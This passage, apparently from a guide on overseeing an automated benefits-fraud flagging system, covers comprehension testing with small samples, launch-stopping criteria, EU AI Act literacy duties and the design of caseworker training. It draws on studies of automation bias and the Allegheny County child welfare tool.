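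(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share who passed, *n* is the number tested and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Passed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | About 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | About 83% to 94% |

With 20 caseworkers, the true share could be as low as 70%, so the agency hasn't shown that 80% understand. The whole interval would have been above 80% only if all 20 had passed. With 100 caseworkers, 88 passes would be enough.

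The sample size in a comprehension test is the number of people tested. Twelve caseworkers who answer six questions each produce 72 answers, but these are much weaker evidence than answers from 72 different caseworkers, because someone who misreads one line is likely to misread related ones.

Comparing two screens takes even more people. Xuan and colleagues calculated that their chatbot experiment needed about 53 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Haag's meta-analysis found a much smaller average benefit from explanations, 0.09 standard deviations. An agency would need about 1,900 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. Few agencies have that many caseworkers, so such a test is realistic only for finding large effects, including serious harm.

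### What a dozen caseworkers can show

A team with only 12 caseworkers can still find most common misreadings. If a quarter of all caseworkers would misread a line, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 12 will. For a mistake that one in ten would make, the chance is 72%. Caseworkers should think aloud as they work through a few claims, so the designer can hear which line they misread. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi stopped after nine interviews because the later ones added little new.

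Testing in rounds makes better use of a small team. The designer could watch four caseworkers, rewrite the lines they misread, watch four more, and test the final version on the last four. Each round needs new caseworkers because anyone who has already taken the test knows too much to judge the next draft fairly. Crowd workers can help find clumsy sentences before the first round, but their decisions on claims would be little evidence of how caseworkers decide.

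A clean result is weaker evidence than a mistake, because even if none of the 12 caseworkers misreads a line, up to about a quarter of a larger workforce plausibly would. But if those 12 are the agency's entire staff, the agency knows how all its current caseworkers read the screen, and would need to test new ones as they join.

### When to stop a launch

The agency should decide in advance which results would stop the launch, because it is easy to explain away a bad result once the software is ready. For a test with 12 caseworkers, it could commit to stopping if:

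- two or more believe that someone has confirmed an overpayment, or that the household has failed to declare a job;
- caseworkers wrongly suspend payment clearly more often with the explanation than without it;
- reviews take longer than the time caseworkers have at work.

The agency needs to define "clearly more often" as a number. If 12 caseworkers each review eight wrongly flagged claims, four with the explanation and four without, there will be 48 decisions on each version. The agency could set the limit at five more wrong suspensions with the explanation than without it. If the explanation made no difference and caseworkers suspended payment on half of these claims, the results would still reach that limit by chance about 18% of the time.

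A researcher would normally consider that risk of a false alarm too high. But for the agency, a false alarm only means another round of testing, whereas if it launches a harmful screen, households lose their income. So the agency shouldn't wait for a statistically significant result before stopping.

Good answers to the six questions don't make up for bad decisions. If caseworkers understand every line but wrongly suspend more payments, the explanation is probably persuading them without helping them check. The agency can then remove the three facts and keep the flag and the rate, provided caseworkers who saw only the flag and rate did well enough to justify using the system.

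## Training operators to use the explanation

A caseworker can understand every line on her screen and still not know what to do when she disagrees with a flag. Before she opens her first flagged claim, the agency can teach her how to reject a flag, what reason to record and whether her manager will back her. It can also teach her the system's known faults, which won't all fit on the screen, and give her practice in spotting them, which she can't get from reading.

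Putting more information on the screen is unlikely to replace training. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, even the most detailed of four interfaces made people no better at telling right advice from wrong. Across the experiment, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Caseworkers need to learn which flags to doubt, because if an agency simply told them to be more sceptical, they might reject many correct flags.

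### What the guidance would teach

In its 2025 report, the EDPS lists seven things that training should at least include. The table applies them to the benefits case.

| EDPS item | What the caseworker would learn |
|---|---|
| How the system works, and its limits | It scores claims from the agency's records and doesn't read letters in the file |
| Examples of failures, and how to respond | It counts a renamed employer twice, so compare the registration numbers |
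| The steps she has to carry out | How to accept or reject a flag and record a reason |
| Tools for correcting a decision | How to restart a payment that she has suspended |
| The purpose of the review | Which is worse here, a wrong suspension or a missed overpayment |
| Criteria for cases that need discretion | How much evidence justifies suspending payment before an investigation ends |
| Adjustments for different levels of experience | More practice on benefit rules for new staff |

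The EDPS's 2026 checklist makes training mandatory for new users. It adds exercises based on known failures, lessons from past incidents, and training on ethical decision-making and the tendency to trust a system too much. It also recommends testing operators regularly without the system, rotating them between tasks so that they don't work from habit, and training top management in oversight. Management training matters because a caseworker who has learned when to reject a flag won't do so if her manager treats every rejection as a mistake. Some of the Polish advisers' managers prohibited overrides altogether.

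Neither list includes a pass mark. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives stricter advice to armed forces on AI systems that support commanders' decisions. It recommends thorough training for all operators, official qualification exams for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification for units that use the systems. A benefits agency doesn't need military qualifications, but it should require caseworkers to show that they can interpret a flag before they are allowed to stop a household's income.

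### AI literacy and competent overseers

Article 4 of the AI Act sets a general duty on AI literacy, which already applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Originally, they had to take measures "to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as the European Commission's *AI Literacy* questions and answers explain. The Digital Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. The legislators reasoned that a strict obligation didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

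An agency could probably meet the new duty with a course that left caseworkers unable to say what is being counted in "60 out of 100". But the agency must still take account of what its staff already know, where they use the system and whom it affects, which is a reason to teach them about flags and households rather than about AI in general. In May 2025, before the duty changed, the Commission advised giving staff a general understanding of AI and then considering what they need to know about the risks of the systems they use, according to the National Law Review's summary. That is still a sensible order for planning a course, though caseworkers need much more of the second part than of the first.

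The Omnibus postponed Article 26's separate requirement for competent, trained overseers but did not change the wording of that requirement or of Article 14. From December 2027, an agency that has only supported its staff's AI literacy may find it hard to argue that its overseers are competent. Records of who passed a test on the system they oversee would be better evidence.

### Learning by guesswork in Allegheny County

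Staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County got little training on a tool that produces a score from 1 to 20. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors there. The tool had been in use for about five years, but workers remembered only superficial training, years earlier, on how to run it and view the score. Few could recall being told which facts it used or how much each one counted, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked.

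The county had published documentation on the tool, but deliberately gave its workers little information about the model because the designers and administrators worried that workers would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. Lacking this information, the workers tried to figure out the model themselves. They bet on what a score would be, discussed puzzling scores with colleagues, and altered the inputs by running the tool with and without a family member to see how much that person's records mattered.

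The workers often guessed the tool's scores accurately, but some scores still surprised them. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) reports that they were also unsure how to use the score alongside their own judgment. They were trying to decide whether a child was safe now, whereas the tool predicted a much later outcome.

A short lesson could have cleared up some of this confusion. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explain that workers see the highest score for any child in a report, so the score may not belong to the child the caller is worried about. The tool can also miss records when one person has two identification numbers. Until November 2018 it predicted both removal from home and another report to the hotline. The next version predicted only removal, so anyone who had learned to guess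 the old scores would have had to learn how the new ones behaved.

These workers didn't follow the score blindly, despite their lack of training. In one case, they overrode a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Kawakami and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which workers reliably detected and overrode erroneous scores. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in screening decisions and removals from home. None of these findings comes from comparing trained workers with untrained ones, so it is hard to say how much better the decisions would have been with more training.

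The EDPS describes a tool used in the Basque Country to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often had too little training to interpret its output, and sometimes followed its recommendations uncritically.

### What experiments on training found

The most direct support for the kind of training caseworkers need is process-control research, cited by the EDPS, in which exposure to failures reduced automation bias. But the EDPS doesn't report how large the reduction was or how long it lasted, and industrial operators usually find out much sooner than caseworkers whether a diagnosis was wrong.

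Teaching people how a model decides has helped less than one might expect. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had only imagined their stay. A simple model classified 86.3% of the reviews correctly, partly because it used patterns that people would hardly notice. For example, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, probably because people who imagine a stay name the city rather than specific places in it.

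In the first experiment, 480 people each judged 20 reviews without help from the model. One group had no training. The others trained with a list of rules from scientific papers, ten example reviews chosen in one of three ways, or both. For each example, people gave their own answer, then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the words that had most influenced the model.

All the trained groups did better than the untrained one, but they were still right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement was statistically significant for the rules alone and for ten examples chosen at random. Differences between the groups accounted for only about 3% of the variation in people's accuracy. The tutorial combining rules and examples was the most popular, with 90% of its users finding it useful, but its benefit was not statistically significant. An agency choosing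 between these tutorials by feedback forms could easily have picked the wrong one.

In the second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial and then judged the reviews with different amounts of help. Those without help were again right about 60% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 70% when the screen highlighted words that suggested a genuine review in green and words that suggested a fake one in red. Adding the model's answer, the rules and the model's accuracy made no further significant difference. Lai and Tan had found a similar improvement from on-screen help in an earlier experiment with hardly any training, so most of this gain probably came from the on-screen help. Lai and colleagues also found that people did better with tutorials and explanations from the simple model than with those from a more complex model, even though the complex model was more accurate (90.9%).

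These tutorials couldn't show people the model's mistakes because the model happened to classify all ten examples correctly. A trainer who picks clear, typical claims could easily end up with no examples of mistakes either. The experiments also measured accuracy but not whether training made people less likely to follow wrong advice.

Before the main experiments, 16 engineering students tried the tutorials while thinking aloud. Those who had only the rules found there were too many to remember and wanted them on the screen. All 12 who saw selected examples were confused about why certain words pointed to a fake, so they made up reasons to help them remember. A caseworker who is told that a recent move raises the score, but not that the reason is unknown, may also make one up.

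General lessons about machine learning look even less promising. Students on an AI course were impressed by a robot that displayed numbers they didn't understand, and the clinicians who knew most about machine learning tended to choose antidepressants less well. But neither experiment included any teaching, so a short course might have a different effect. Lessons about a model's weak points would be closer to what operators need. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may gain more from recognising situations that affect a model's reliability than from knowing how its parts fit together. They cite work by Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag on using examples to teach people when to defer to a model.

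Several experiments described in earlier sections also used feedback, a warning or a chatbot to teach people about a system. The table lists them alongside the training studies.

| What people learned | Result | Less overreliance? | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a system fails, by seeing it happen (research cited by the EDPS) | Less automation bias | Yes | The EDPS gives no period |
| How a model spots fake reviews (Lai and colleagues) | Slightly better accuracy | Not measured | Same session |
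| How far to believe an AI's stated confidence, from feedback on 50 answers (Li and Steyvers) | Much better judgments of when an overconfident AI was right | Not measured directly | During the 50 answers |
| That an AI was overconfident or underconfident, from a warning and feedback (Li, Yang and colleagues) | Most people noticed, but they trusted its good answers less too | No significant gain in accuracy | Same experiment |
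| What a chart can't show, from a chatbot (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi) | People recognised more questions that the chart couldn't answer | Not measured | Immediately afterwards |

Repeated practice with quick feedback produced the largest improvement, and seeing failures is the only method here with evidence that it reduces overreliance. A session for caseworkers should therefore include both. None of the four experiments shows whether people remembered what they had learned a month later, so the agency will have to test that itself.

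### When training covers for a bad screen

Managers can use training as an excuse for not fixing a bad screen. Adding a slide to a course is cheaper than changing software, and if a caseworker then misreads the screen, they can say they trained her. The EDPS warns against blaming operators for failures that also have technical and organisational causes. In its checklist, it advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

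The fake-review experiments support this objection, since coloured words on the screen seem to have helped people more than a tutorial did. A better screen also helps every caseworker, including new staff and those who have forgotten their training.

The benefits system's fault with renamed employers, for example, was present in 16 of the 40 wrong flags among past claims with high scores. The agency could teach every caseworker to compare registration numbers, or it could have the software compare them before it calculates the score. With the second option, some of the 16 claims might still be flagged for other reasons, but nobody would have to catch the double counting by hand. Training is a reasonable stopgap until the software is ready.

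Information a caseworker needs about one particular claim should generally appear on the screen. Training should cover what applies to many claims, and skills that take practice, such as deciding when there is enough evidence to suspend payment. To check that caseworkers don't need training to understand what the screen should make clear, the agency can give the comprehension test to a few of them before they are trained. If they can't tell what the rate counts, the designer should rewrite that line on the screen.

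### A session for the benefits caseworkers

Kawakami and colleagues recommend planning training backwards, a method they take from research on teaching. The trainer first decides what people should be able to do afterwards, then how to measure it, and then which exercises to use. They sketched two exercises for the child welfare workers but hadn't yet tested them. In the first, workers make decisions on past cases and get immediate feedback. In the second, they practise guessing the tool's score. The first looks more useful for caseworkers, because in the apartment experiments the people who were best at predicting the model's output didn't use the model any better.

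After the session, a caseworker should be able to say what the rate counts, find the common faults, and reject a flag with a reason that a colleague could check. This takes just under four hours:

| Part | Time | What caseworkers do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the screen | 20 minutes | Explain each line of one flagged claim in their own words |
| Known failures | 40 minutes | Look for the fault in five wrongly flagged claims |
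| Rejecting a flag | 20 minutes | Reject a flag in a copy of the software, record a reason and restart a payment, with their manager present |
| Practice | 100 minutes | Decide ten closed claims and get feedback after each |
| Pass test, the next day | 50 minutes | Answer six questions and decide five new claims |

Four of the five failures could involve two renamed employers, a recent payslip the system missed and an adult who had moved out. The fifth should be a wrong flag that caseworkers can't detect from the file, so that they learn that careful checking won't catch every mistake. The trainer has to explain that these claims were all chosen because the system got them wrong. Otherwise caseworkers may start to distrust correct flags, as people did when researchers warned them about an AI's confidence.

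The ten practice claims should then have the same rate of overpayments as the claims operators see at work, with six overpayments and four correct claims. With eight minutes for each decision and two for feedback, the practice takes 100 minutes.

Feedback should be based on what investigators found, not what the system predicted, or caseworkers will learn to agree with the system. It should also cover how the caseworker reached the decision. If a caseworker keeps paying a household without comparing the registration numbers and turns out to be right, the trainer should still point out the missing check.

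The pass test needs the same distinction. Someone who tossed a coin on each of the five claims would get at least four right about 19% of the time. The agency can therefore require at least four right decisions and every relevant check, and confirm the checks from a log of the records each caseworker opened. For the written part, it can use the six comprehension questions with a new claim. Holding the test the next day shows whether caseworkers remember the lesson overnight, a longer delay than in most of the experiments.

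A caseworker who fails should practise on other claims and take a new version of the test. Until she passes, a colleague should review her suspensions. If several people fail on the same line of the screen, the designer should rewrite that line before anyone repeats the course.

About three months later, the agency can give everyone five more closed claims. It should remove the flag from some of them to see whether caseworkers can still judge a claim on their own. This follows the EDPS's advice to test people without the system.

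The agency also needs to decide in advance which changes to the system will trigger retraining:

| Change | What caseworkers need |
|---|---|
| The rate on the screen changes slightly | A short notice |
| The agency lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 | New practice claims, because only about 25 in 100 flags will be right instead of 60 |
| The model gains or loses a factor | New failure cases and a new pass test |
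| Caseworkers report a new kind of wrong flag | A practice claim that contains it |
| Developers fix a known fault | Practice without the old shortcut, and a new pass test |

Improving the system can make earlier training harmful. Once the software stops counting renamed employers twice, two names for one company will no longer be a sign that the score is too high. Caseworkers trained on the old version may still reject flags for that reason and miss real overpayments, so they should practise on the new version before it goes live.
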